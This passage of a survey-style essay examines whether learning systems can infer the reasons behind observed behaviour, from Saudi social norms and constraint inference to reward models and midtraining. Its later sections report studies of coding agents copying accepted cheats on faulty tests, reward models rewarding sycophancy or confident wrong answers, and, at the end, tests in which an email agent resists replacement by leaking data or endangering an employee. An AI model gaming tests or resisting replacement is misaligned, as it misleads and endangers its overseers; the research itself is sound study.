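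The model doesn't fit the Riyadh men perfectly either. Its threshold is always below 50%, so men who expected 63% support should already have let their wives work if they wanted to. A man who guesses 63% correctly identifies the majority view and misjudges only the size of the majority. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the expectation that affects behavior may be lower than the one they measured. When they later asked about neighbors in general, the men who had received no information guessed only 44%.

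The men may have had another reason. Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang (2023), in *A Family of Norms*, surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh. The students overwhelmingly supported women's right to work outside the home and underestimated how many others did. But 86% of the men and 77% of the women said that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and they did not overestimate how many others agreed with this. Telling students how many others supported women working had no effect on most of their related beliefs and made one more negative. So a man could support women's right to work, know that his neighbors do too, and still want his own wife at home while their children are young.

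About 65% of the wives in the Riyadh experiment had a job, but most of them worked from home. A learner could therefore rule out that the men objected to their wives earning money. It still couldn't distinguish worry about the neighbors' opinion from worry about the children, because working from home avoids both. A man worried about his children should respond more to good childcare than to news of the neighbors' support, while the reverse should hold for a man worried about the neighbors.

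When a learner can't tell which beliefs lie behind someone's behavior, it can work out what the person might do under each possibility, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proposes for AI systems. For the Riyadh men, these predictions would have ranged from no change to a large one. An anthropologist could not have narrowed that range much by asking the men what their neighbors thought, because the men would have repeated their mistake. They had few chances to correct it, since 59% of the men in a later national survey said they rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives.

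## Can a learner tell a norm from a habit, and its purpose from its pattern?

Suppose visitors to the no-shoes household also hang their coats on the left-hand hook because it is nearer to the door. Taking off one's shoes is a norm there, but the choice of hook is only a habit. A record of visits would show two equally regular patterns. The difference appears when someone departs from them, since a guest who keeps their shoes on gets a frown, but nobody notices a coat on the right-hand hook.

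IRL would assign a value to each pattern, as if visitors liked both. Norm learning tries to infer explicit rules, mainly from sanctions and compliance, especially when complying is inconvenient. It doesn't have to assume that people agree with a rule. In Riyadh, a norm learner could have learned a rule against wives working outside the home without concluding that most husbands believed in it.

### Rules from what people avoid

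Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rules from cases where people pass up an option that would plainly suit them. They start with a known reward, such as getting somewhere quickly, and assume that people are more likely to take better routes. Their program then searches for a constraint, meaning a set of forbidden states or actions, that rules out as much of the expected behavior as possible without ruling out anything people actually did.

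In an invented example, people walk from a gate to a library and care only about time. Crossing the lawn takes two minutes, the gravel path takes four and the road takes five. If the probability of a route is proportional to exp(−minutes), 84% of people should cross the lawn, 11% should take the path and 4% the road. But ten people in a row take the path or the road. Without a rule, the chance of all ten avoiding the lawn is about one in a hundred million. "Keep off the lawn" rules out 84% of the expected walks and none of the ten observed ones, so the program would choose that rule.

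The program outputs a list of forbidden things without the reasons for them. People may walk around a lawn to protect the grass, to avoid a fine, or because the lawn is a swamp. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. The program would treat both the legal limit and the physical one as constraints.

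The method also requires every demonstration to respect the rule, so a single person who crosses the lawn would keep the program from learning it. Unless the reward is specified in advance, the program also can't distinguish walkers who are following a rule from walkers who just dislike grass. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why these methods generally take the reward as given.

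### Rules that depend on what happened before

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue in *Value Alignment or Misalignment* that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can miss a norm even after observing perfect compliance. Their abstract example has three states, which can be pictured as a north gate, a south gate and a courtyard between them. A guard who enters the courtyard from the north gate must go on to the south gate, and vice versa. If the states record only where the guard is, no reward function can express this rule, because going north from the courtyard earns the same reward wherever the guard came from. A program that follows the rewards will therefore go the wrong way half the time.

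Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had a program search for a logical formula instead of a reward function. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic, so a rule can refer to earlier events. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) explains how the program compares rules. For each rule, it counts how many moments it would have to remove from the record for the rest to comply, then subtracts the same count for someone acting at random. "Always be shoeless indoors" does well because visitors comply and someone acting at random wouldn't. "Never fly indoors" gets no credit because someone acting at random would comply too. The search also favors shorter rules.

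Their test case is a robot that looks after a patient. Once the patient consents to care, the robot must give it until the patient withdraws consent, and then give none until the patient consents again. The researchers trained a standard IRL program on correct behavior, using states that showed consent or its withdrawal only at the moment the patient signaled it. Over 500 trials, the program did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of its steps.

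A designer could fix this by adding the patient's current wishes to the state. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that the designer would have to know which parts of the past matter, which is almost the same as already knowing the norm. But someone also has to supply their method with terms like "consent given", and they concede that the method would take a long time to find a rule this complex.

A hospital that believes in patients' right to decide and one that only fears lawsuits would both behave in exactly this way, so the formula isn't a reason, though it looks like one because it mentions consent.

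The program also finds rules where there are none. In another test, the demonstrator moved around a four-by-four grid to collect random rewards and followed no norm. The program produced rules anyway, and in many cases following them earned about as much reward as the demonstrator had. Kasenberg and colleagues consider this a strength, since it can be useful to describe behavior by a rule even if nobody holds it. But it means the program would turn the visitors' habit into the rule "always use the left-hand hook".

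### Rules learned from a group

One person's behavior may be a quirk, but a norm should show up across a group. The simulated agents in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) rely on this. They pick apples beside a river that slowly gets dirty, and each agent assumes that the others follow a common set of rules while pursuing their own interests. It updates its confidence in each possible rule by Bayes' theorem:

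P(rule | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | rule) P(rule)

Suppose an agent would take a nearby apple from someone else's land 80% of the time if no rule forbade it, but 5% of the time if a rule did. (These numbers are invented.) The agent is then 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely to leave each apple if the rule exists. A learner that starts out 1% confident that the rule exists would be 52% confident after seeing the agent leave three apples and 96% confident after five.

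Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put one learner among three experienced agents who followed five rules, out of 68 that the learner considered possible. After 300 steps, the learner had accepted 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. Some of the others overlapped logically with real rules, and some came from accidental patterns. For example, regular cleaning had kept the river from ever getting more than 55% dirty, so learners concluded that nobody may move when it is dirtier than that. The experiments did not include sanctions, but sanctions would not have exposed this mistake, since nobody had a chance to break the imaginary rule.

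Learners also tended to miss a real rule that was hard to follow. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, which meant chasing the cleaners, and the learners' average confidence in this rule reached only 0.4.

The program outputs a probability for each rule. Some rules include a condition, such as "cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty", and a person can easily guess the purpose. The program cannot represent that purpose, so it would treat "cleaners must dance when the river is more than 30% dirty" the same way.

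In another experiment, three agents began with no norms. Each tried out rules that might exist, and the others took this as evidence that those rules existed. The agents eventually agreed on a set of rules, many of which served no purpose.

### Rules with no obvious use

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule important if following it gives someone else a direct material benefit, and silly if it doesn't. By this definition, speed limits are important and dress codes are silly, although the people who follow a silly rule may care about it deeply.

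Their main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, and shot most of their game with shotguns. They use only dark feathers and smoke them over a grill, which seems to do nothing for the arrow. A program that kept only what makes an arrow work would drop much of this. But the Awá mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with brightly colored feathers, and he is the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

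Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used simulations to show how silly rules could help a group survive. Each group had 100 members, and staying was worthwhile only if more than half of them would punish violations. Members could learn the share of punishers only by watching one another, and silly rules gave them more occasions to watch. In one test, 60% of members were punishers, but a shock had left everyone unsure of this. When nine out of ten interactions involved silly rules, about 75% of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members remaining. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even if they survived.

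When only 40% were punishers, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. These results hold only if silly rules take little effort to follow and enforce. When they took a lot of effort, they made stable groups more likely to collapse. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

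The simulations don't establish that this is why the Awá care about feathers. But people clearly enforce both important and silly rules, so enforcement doesn't show what purpose a rule serves, or whether it serves one. A learner that gives every enforced rule the same importance will do well when it can follow them all. When it can't, it may break an important rule to keep a silly one, like a doorkeeper who delays a paramedic by making her take off her boots.

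"Silly" is also an etic label, an outsider's description. The Awá do have a rationale, which is that they associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors. Only women use the feathers, to make headbands and bracelets that men wear in religious rituals. The simulations suggest a function that the Awá might not recognize, letting people see whether others still enforce the rules. Someone who recorded only who mocked whom would learn neither the rationale nor the function.

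### A newcomer who gets no answer

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can learn arbitrary rules from the way a group treats them, using 48 norms for written messages. One requires a lightning-bolt emoji, another requires the word "true" exactly twice, and another replaces "therefore" with the made-up word "plok".

A newcomer, a small model that doesn't know the norm, debates difficult exam questions with two models that do. The two models share their answers and reasoning if the newcomer's message follows the norm, and otherwise reply only "No response." Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first and then takes part more and more. It has good reason to learn the norm, because its answers become more accurate when the others share their reasoning.

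A memory of past debates was not enough. Newcomers that could look back at their last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norm, even when they ran on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Their accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. The researchers then added a module that edits each message before the newcomer sends it, and tried four designs:

- *Direct Edit* shows a model some of the group's conversations and tells it to match their patterns.
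- *Infer + Edit* first writes down what the norm seems to be and then applies it.
- *Contrastive* compares the group's messages with newcomer messages that got no answer.
- *Theory of Mind* also estimates what each member of the group believes the norm is, and whether that member is enforcing it.

The modules helped considerably but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the norm 61% of the time on average, while Infer + Edit ranged from 6% to 63% depending on the model. Some failures had little to do with understanding the norm. Modules included a required check mark 79% of the time but met a requirement to use "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time. Language models are bad at counting their own words. The Contrastive module's editing instructions also ban special characters, although many of the norms require one.

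Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced. The better a newcomer followed the norm, the more it also copied these habits, and many newcomers copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module inferred that every response must contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

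Some of this copying is unsurprising. Direct Edit's instructions call for it, and neither Direct Edit nor Infer + Edit uses rejected messages, so they have no sanctions to learn from. The two modules that do use rejected messages copied somewhat less. But the model still listed the habits under Theory of Mind, where its instructions are to look for what every member of the group does.

A newcomer that copies everything also misses evidence. If its messages always contain all four items, it always gets an answer and never finds out that the lightning bolt would have been enough. To learn whether the star matters, it would have to leave it out on purpose and see whether the others still reply. Wynn and colleagues suggest designing systems that assess whether the group would have punished a message without a given behavior.

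Copying may simply be a sensible precaution when it has no downside, so the researchers gave it one. They limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the others long-winded habits such as opening with a sonnet. A newcomer that knew what the group enforced would have skipped the sonnet and kept the norm. Instead, nearly all combinations of module and model got worse at both answering the questions and following the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best model for the modules, both scores fell by more than half. The models in these modules were small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones might do better.

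Young children copy needless actions too. If an adult taps a box before opening it, many children will also tap it. Psychologists call this over-imitation, and some think children do it because they take the tap to be a norm. But children are selective. Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Stefanie Keupp and colleagues, who found that preschoolers consider material costs when deciding which needless actions to copy. The models showed no such selectivity, though this is only a rough comparison because opening a box is very different from debating exam questions.

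### When the group accepts a cheat

Learning from sanctions works only if the group enforces the right things. Arnold and colleagues imagine a shopper who can buy a trinket worth $60 for $30, or steal it and risk a penalty of 100. If the chance of getting caught is below 30%, stealing pays better on average, and a program that learns from such shoppers will learn to steal. They acknowledge that this problem affects learning from observation in general, not only inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

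Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found something similar among language-model agents that write and test code. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, giving each a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In teams with a shared record of past work, 4% of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated. The tests were meant to check that the code worked, but the agents followed what the tests accepted.

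Disapproval discouraged cheating less than one might expect. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance and penalizing the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why changing only the label on the same code changed how many agents copied it. But the record also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest attempt had passed, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Both probably played a part. Not every model copied the cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them.

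### Knowing the rule and knowing why

Arnold and colleagues object that even if an IRL program observed the right behavior in every state, it might "know what to do, but not why to do it". They want machines to represent norms explicitly so that they can account for their actions. Someone standing in line, for example, can explain that they are waiting for a ticket, or that this is how a line works. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* likewise argues that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify what it did.

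However, explicit rules don't explain why people hold them. "This is how a line works" justifies standing at the back but doesn't explain why people should take turns. The rule about the patient's consent has the same limitation, so the objection to IRL applies to norm inference too. An explicit rule can also be wrong, like the one that required "velmish". And agents may break even a correct rule, as those in Vaid's teams did although they had it in writing.

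The better argument for explicit rules is that people and other agents can discuss and correct them in words. When Vaid's record had no labels, a chat message that named the rule and the faulty test reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. But once the record had labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Knowing a rule's wording is also not enough when circumstances change. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, use "spirit" for the often unstated criteria for how to follow a norm in such cases. For example, a driver should stop at a red light but needn't wait forever at a broken one. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting for a light stopped on the ramp between the street and the sidewalk and blocked a person in a wheelchair who was crossing. Arnold and Scheutz argue that a learner may not be able to tell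 from praise and blame why people enforced a norm in one case and not in another. They propose combining learning from data with common-sense inference.

The newcomers in the debates had this kind of feedback, since "No response." gives no reason. But their failure doesn't test the argument about spirit, because a rule that requires a lightning bolt has no purpose that could justify an exception. Testing it would require a norm with a purpose and a case in which the wording and the purpose conflict, such as a guest in brand-new shoes.

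One of Vaid's experiments comes closer. A note above the accepted cheat said the test was known to be faulty, which gave agents a reason to think that passing it proved nothing. This note reduced copying by gpt-4.1 from 86% to 44%. A note that the record was for information only, which gave no such reason, reduced it only to 80%. But with gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, the note about the faulty test reduced copying only from 95% to 81%.

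## Do people's choices between two answers show why they chose?

Companies that train chatbots usually work with choices instead of sanctions. A rater picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the record usually doesn't include the rater's reason.

### From clicks to scores

Preference models, also called reward models, usually connect an answer's score to raters' choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers a and b have the scores u(a) and u(b), the probability that a rater picks a is

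P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

This is the softmax rule from inverse reinforcement learning, with two options and β = 1. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a chatbot to produce answers with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from its original behavior. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the result of perfect training:

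new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(score / c)

Here c is the strength of the penalty. The smaller it is, the more the scores change the chatbot.

### Accurate, or just long?

In an invented example, every pair consists of a long, accurate answer and a short, inaccurate one, and raters choose the long, accurate one 90% of the time. An answer's score includes one weight if it is accurate and another if it is long. The two weights must add up to ln 9, or about 2.20, but the choices don't show how to divide this total between them. The same problem arose with dirt and disrespect in the no-shoes household.

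Then the chatbot produces a short, accurate answer. Suppose it originally gave short, accurate answers and long, inaccurate ones equally often, and c is 0.5:

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Short, accurate answer beats a long, inaccurate one | Short, accurate answer beats a long, accurate one | Short, accurate answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 99% |
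| 1.10 | 1.10 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 10% | 10% | 1% |

All three models fit the raters' choices equally well. But training a chatbot with the model that puts all the weight on length would take it from being right half the time to almost always giving long, wrong answers.

A few comparisons between a short, accurate answer and a long, inaccurate one would help tell the models apart. If raters compared enough answers of every kind, the Bradley-Terry formula would determine all the scores, apart from a constant added to the scores of all answers to the same prompt. In real data, accuracy and length aren't perfectly correlated, so the choices contain some evidence about each, though this evidence is weaker when the correlation is stronger.

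### What preference models pick up

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this with simulated robots. They generated the preferences from a reward they wrote themselves, so they could check what the model learned. In one task, a robot feeds a person with a spoon. After training on 52,326 comparisons, the model picked the better of two new attempts 97.6% of the time. But a robot trained on the model's scores succeeded at feeding only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward.

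In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face, so moving it closer to the mouth usually also meant moving it farther back. The model learned to reward moving it back. The trained robot carried the spoon toward the back of the person's head and even behind it, and the model scored this higher than successful feeding.

Reward models for chatbots have similar problems. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school math problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. A model that scored answers only on correctness would rank both correct versions above the incorrect one equally often. None of the five did. An older model favored the padded version, while several newer ones gave it lower scores, sometimes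 below the incorrect answer. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that standard reward models gave longer math answers much lower scores.

Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, which reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored confident wrong answers above hedged wrong answers. A rater may choose a confident answer because confidence is often a sign of knowledge. If a model learns to score confidence itself highly, it will reward a chatbot for sounding sure when it's wrong.

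Correcting one attribute of a model's answers at a time can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter but also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. The researchers prove that no score measured on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that only shifts the problem to another attribute, even if the testers know the true value of every answer. Testers have to examine what the model produces after training and track several attributes at once. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported the evidence needed to show that the correction had succeeded.

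### When raters have different standards

So far, all the raters could have had the same reason. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when raters' reasons differ. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the model's inputs, such as who the rater is.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students about college, using the students' own choices between answers. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose, using invented point values, that 80% are high-income and lose 1 point when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average. But if all students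 choose the answer that is better for them, the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons, and its fitted score is 1.39 below that of the other answer.

If the grant were worth only 2 points to low-income students, the choices would be the same, but mentioning it would do harm on average (−0.4 points). A choice shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average values from such choices, however many it has. If all pairs are equally likely to come up, the standard method instead ranks the answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that uses the average share of comparisons each answer wins.

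The researchers also examined a widely used dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

| Choices used for training | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with raters about which answer was more helpful |
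| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show whether a high score comes from helpfulness alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had a model estimate a range of scores for each answer. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than from hidden context. This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness choices and 0.77 for the harmlessness choices, but only 0.53 for the two together.

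A model can detect that raters used different standards without data on which rater used which, but it can't identify those standards, because different values, different instructions and mistakes all widen the range of scores. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends adjusting for raters' own objectives, but that is possible only if someone recorded them.

A single rater can have conflicting standards too. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) imagine someone who must choose between saving their own mother and saving a thousand people from a runaway trolley. If the person has to answer, the choice will look as decisive as any other. In simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities.

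Other priorities concern a whole series of decisions. For example, someone may want an automated system not to harm one group disproportionately. Whether the system should spare that group in one case then depends on what it does in all the others. Flanigan and Si prove that case-by-case comparisons cannot reveal some priorities of this kind, even if the learner is set up to look for them.

### Reading principles back out of choices

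Some researchers try to recover raters' principles from the choices. In Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go in the opposite direction:

1. A language model sees pairs of answers with the raters' choices and proposes principles that would explain each choice.
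2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the researchers compare the results with the raters' choices.
5. The principles that do best form the constitution.

The researchers test the constitution by giving it to a language model and measuring how often the model reproduces choices that weren't used to write it. But language models can already predict what people usually like. On ordinary choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o did about as well without the constitution as with it. The researchers therefore reversed all the choices and used the same method to produce a new constitution. GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices with the new constitution and 27% without it. In a larger run, the figures were 61% and 34%.

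These constitutions clearly contain information about the choices. But the method also produced principles that fit the reversed choices, which no rater made and which therefore had no reasons behind them. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show whether raters used the principles and that several constitutions may explain the same data equally well. One principle they tested, which hardly any rater would give as a reason, was to select the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It matched 57.7% of the choices it applied to in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics.

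In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each of two answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, describes each difference using about four out of 32 features. A language model puts the features into words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then estimate how much each feature affects an answer's chance of winning when both answers are equally long.

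Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing. For 5,000 choices in one dataset, Community Alignment, raters had also written brief explanations, which the method never used. A language model matched 60.4% of these explanations to at least one feature active in the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. So the features often correspond to something raters would mention, though a good part of the agreement is due to chance.

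The method also identifies preferences that a dataset can't reveal. For example, if every pair contains either two secular answers or two traditional ones, the choices don't show which kind raters prefer.

Even a correct description of people's choices can suggest the wrong reason for them. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability reduced an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, so the raters were apparently rejecting answers that went off topic. The choices would also fit raters who didn't care about the environment, but 75% of these raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The two explanations have opposite implications when a user asks how to live more sustainably. A reward model that had learned to penalize the subject would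 give low scores to the answers this user wants.

### Do different principles fit equally well?

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that substantially different lists of principles can reproduce people's choices about equally well. They compared the original method with a refined version that discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones. The original tended to produce narrow principles about the surface of the text, and the refined version produced principles closer to the task. On average, a language model reproduced 64.5% of raters' choices using the original lists and 65.5% using the refined ones.

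This is weaker than the underdetermination that Dietrich and List proved for moral theories, where different reasons lead to exactly the same verdicts. Two lists that each reproduce 65% of the choices may do so on different pairs of answers, and could agree with each other on as few as 30% of the pairs. Each list also leaves about a third of the choices unexplained, so a better list might exist.

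A list of principles doesn't fully determine the choices. If one principle favors the concise answer and another the thorough one, something has to decide between them. Clifford and colleagues applied the same lists in two ways, by giving the whole list to a language model and by counting each principle as one vote. The two methods gave the same result only 73% of the time. Different language models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both rated a principle relevant, they picked the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when one model judged twice. Some of the success in reproducing choices therefore comes from the language model's own preferences rather than from the list.

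Developers can also write the principles first and use choices only to estimate their weights. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) divided Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 behaviors that a language model can score separately. They estimated weights for 89 of these from rankings by language models using the constitution as a guide. The resulting reward favored sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, which the constitution discourages.

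Because each behavior had its own weight, the researchers could find this weight and turn it into a penalty. Chatbots trained on the corrected reward were much less influenced by users' opinions. But the researchers couldn't have learned from the rankings that the weight was a mistake; they needed to know what the constitution was meant to achieve.

They also couldn't identify sycophancy from an answer alone, since a chatbot may agree with a user who happens to be right. So they removed the user's opinion from the prompt, generated new answers and checked whether the substance changed. This separates answers given because of the user's opinion from those given for other reasons, at least for a chatbot, which can answer the same question again without remembering the first time.

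### Are preferences enough?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that these difficulties come from treating preferences as basic. A preference only ranks two options. It can mean that someone tends to choose one, likes it more, or judges it better all things considered. People construct preferences from their values and reasons, for example by asking whether an answer is honest or a film is beautiful. Someone who knows only the ranking probably can't extend it to new options in ways the person who made it would endorse.

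One could try to meet this objection by treating honesty and beauty as weighted features, as Gaebler and colleagues did with behaviors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see some merit in this but point out two problems. First, a weighted sum assumes that people can always trade one value against another. But someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may think that neither option is better and that they aren't equally good either. Second, values are not simple properties of an answer. To judge whether an answer is helpful, one must work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the answer gets them closer to it.

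One proposal is to model decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options by each value separately, then weigh the values against each other as far as they can, and then decide. Decisions alone may not reveal the first two stages, so the proposal would also draw on what language models have learned about words like "honest" from human writing.

Defenders of preferences can reply that choices are at least measurable. Anyone can check whether a reward model predicts raters' later choices, but their true reasons are much harder to verify. And in the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a single numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if those preferences meet certain consistency conditions, whatever the reasons behind them.

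Preferences also seem neutral between moral views. A Kantian and a utilitarian who both choose the honest answer produce the same data, so the developer doesn't have to decide which of them is right. This is an advantage when people agree about what a chatbot should do but not about why.

This neutrality is limited, however. When raters disagree, the developer needs a rule for combining their choices, and the Pell Grant example shows that different rules can favor different students. Developers also don't accept every preference. On the public comparison site LMArena, refusing a request reduced an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and raters often chose a toxic answer instead. Movva and colleagues made a moral judgment about which preferences should count when they reversed the choices in 1,000 such pairs. The change raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from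 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%.

Testing a model on more choices has a similar limit. If the longer answers are also the more accurate ones, a model that rewards length will predict further choices of the same kind as well as one that rewards accuracy. The raters' reason matters when developers use the model's scores to change what the chatbot writes, because training can produce answers unlike any that the raters compared.

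## Do models given the same examples but different reasons act differently in new cases?

Training a preference model on answers that are both long and accurate can teach it to reward length. AI researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization*, in which a program behaves well in cases like those it trained on but skillfully pursues a different goal in new ones. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps to reach a coin at the far right of each level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and kept running right. Getting the coin and going right had required the same moves throughout its training.

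That program had only its rewards to learn from. Language models can also learn from text, so developers can give them an explanation of why the behavior in the examples is right. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether such explanations change what models do in cases that the examples don't cover.

### Two reasons to like cream cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small Meta model trained to predict text but not yet to chat, and trained each copy on a different large set of artificial documents about a chatbot's values. One set explained the chatbot's taste in cheese by a preference for affordable, easy-to-get things, and the other by attachment to America. They then trained both copies on the same chat transcripts, with statements like "I prefer cream cheese over Brie".

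The researchers then asked both copies about subjects unrelated to cheese. The copy with the affordability documents tended to prefer cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, while the copy with the America documents tended to take pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese transcripts were identical for both copies, so they can't explain this difference.

The method is called midtraining because the reading comes between a model's first training on text and its later training on examples. A Model Spec is a document describing how a developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's own spec as a formal framework for model behavior.

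The documents alone could have made the models thrifty or patriotic, without affecting what they learned from the cheese transcripts. As a control, Li and colleagues gave some copies the documents and general chat training but no cheese transcripts. On average over four training runs, these copies showed the intended values less than copies that got both the documents and the transcripts.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, proposed a stricter test. Let T be how often a model expresses a value. The documents change what the examples teach only if the combined effect is larger than the two separate effects added together:

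T(both) − T(examples only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives pro-American answers 40% of the time when given neither the examples nor the documents, 45% when given only the examples, and 50% when given only the documents. If the two effects add up, a model given both will give pro-American answers 55% of the time. If it gives them 65% of the time, the extra 10 points come from combining the examples with the documents.

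Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models, as closely as they could without all of the original data and scoring code. Here is the extra effect in percentage points:

| Model | Affordability | America |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | −4.0 | +16.0 |
| Gemma | +11.5 | +4.3 |
| OLMo | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| Qwen | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | +19.9 | +1.0 |
| Granite | +8.4 | +6.2 |

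Six of the twelve effects are clearly above zero, Gemma's effect for America is borderline, and the other five could be due to chance. In three models, copies with the America documents expressed more pro-American views without the cheese transcripts than with them. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the variation between models may be noise. A supplied reason can change what a model learns from examples, but not reliably.

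### Explaining why to accept being replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. In tests of *agentic misalignment*, a model works as a company's email agent and discovers that the company may replace it. It can then try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

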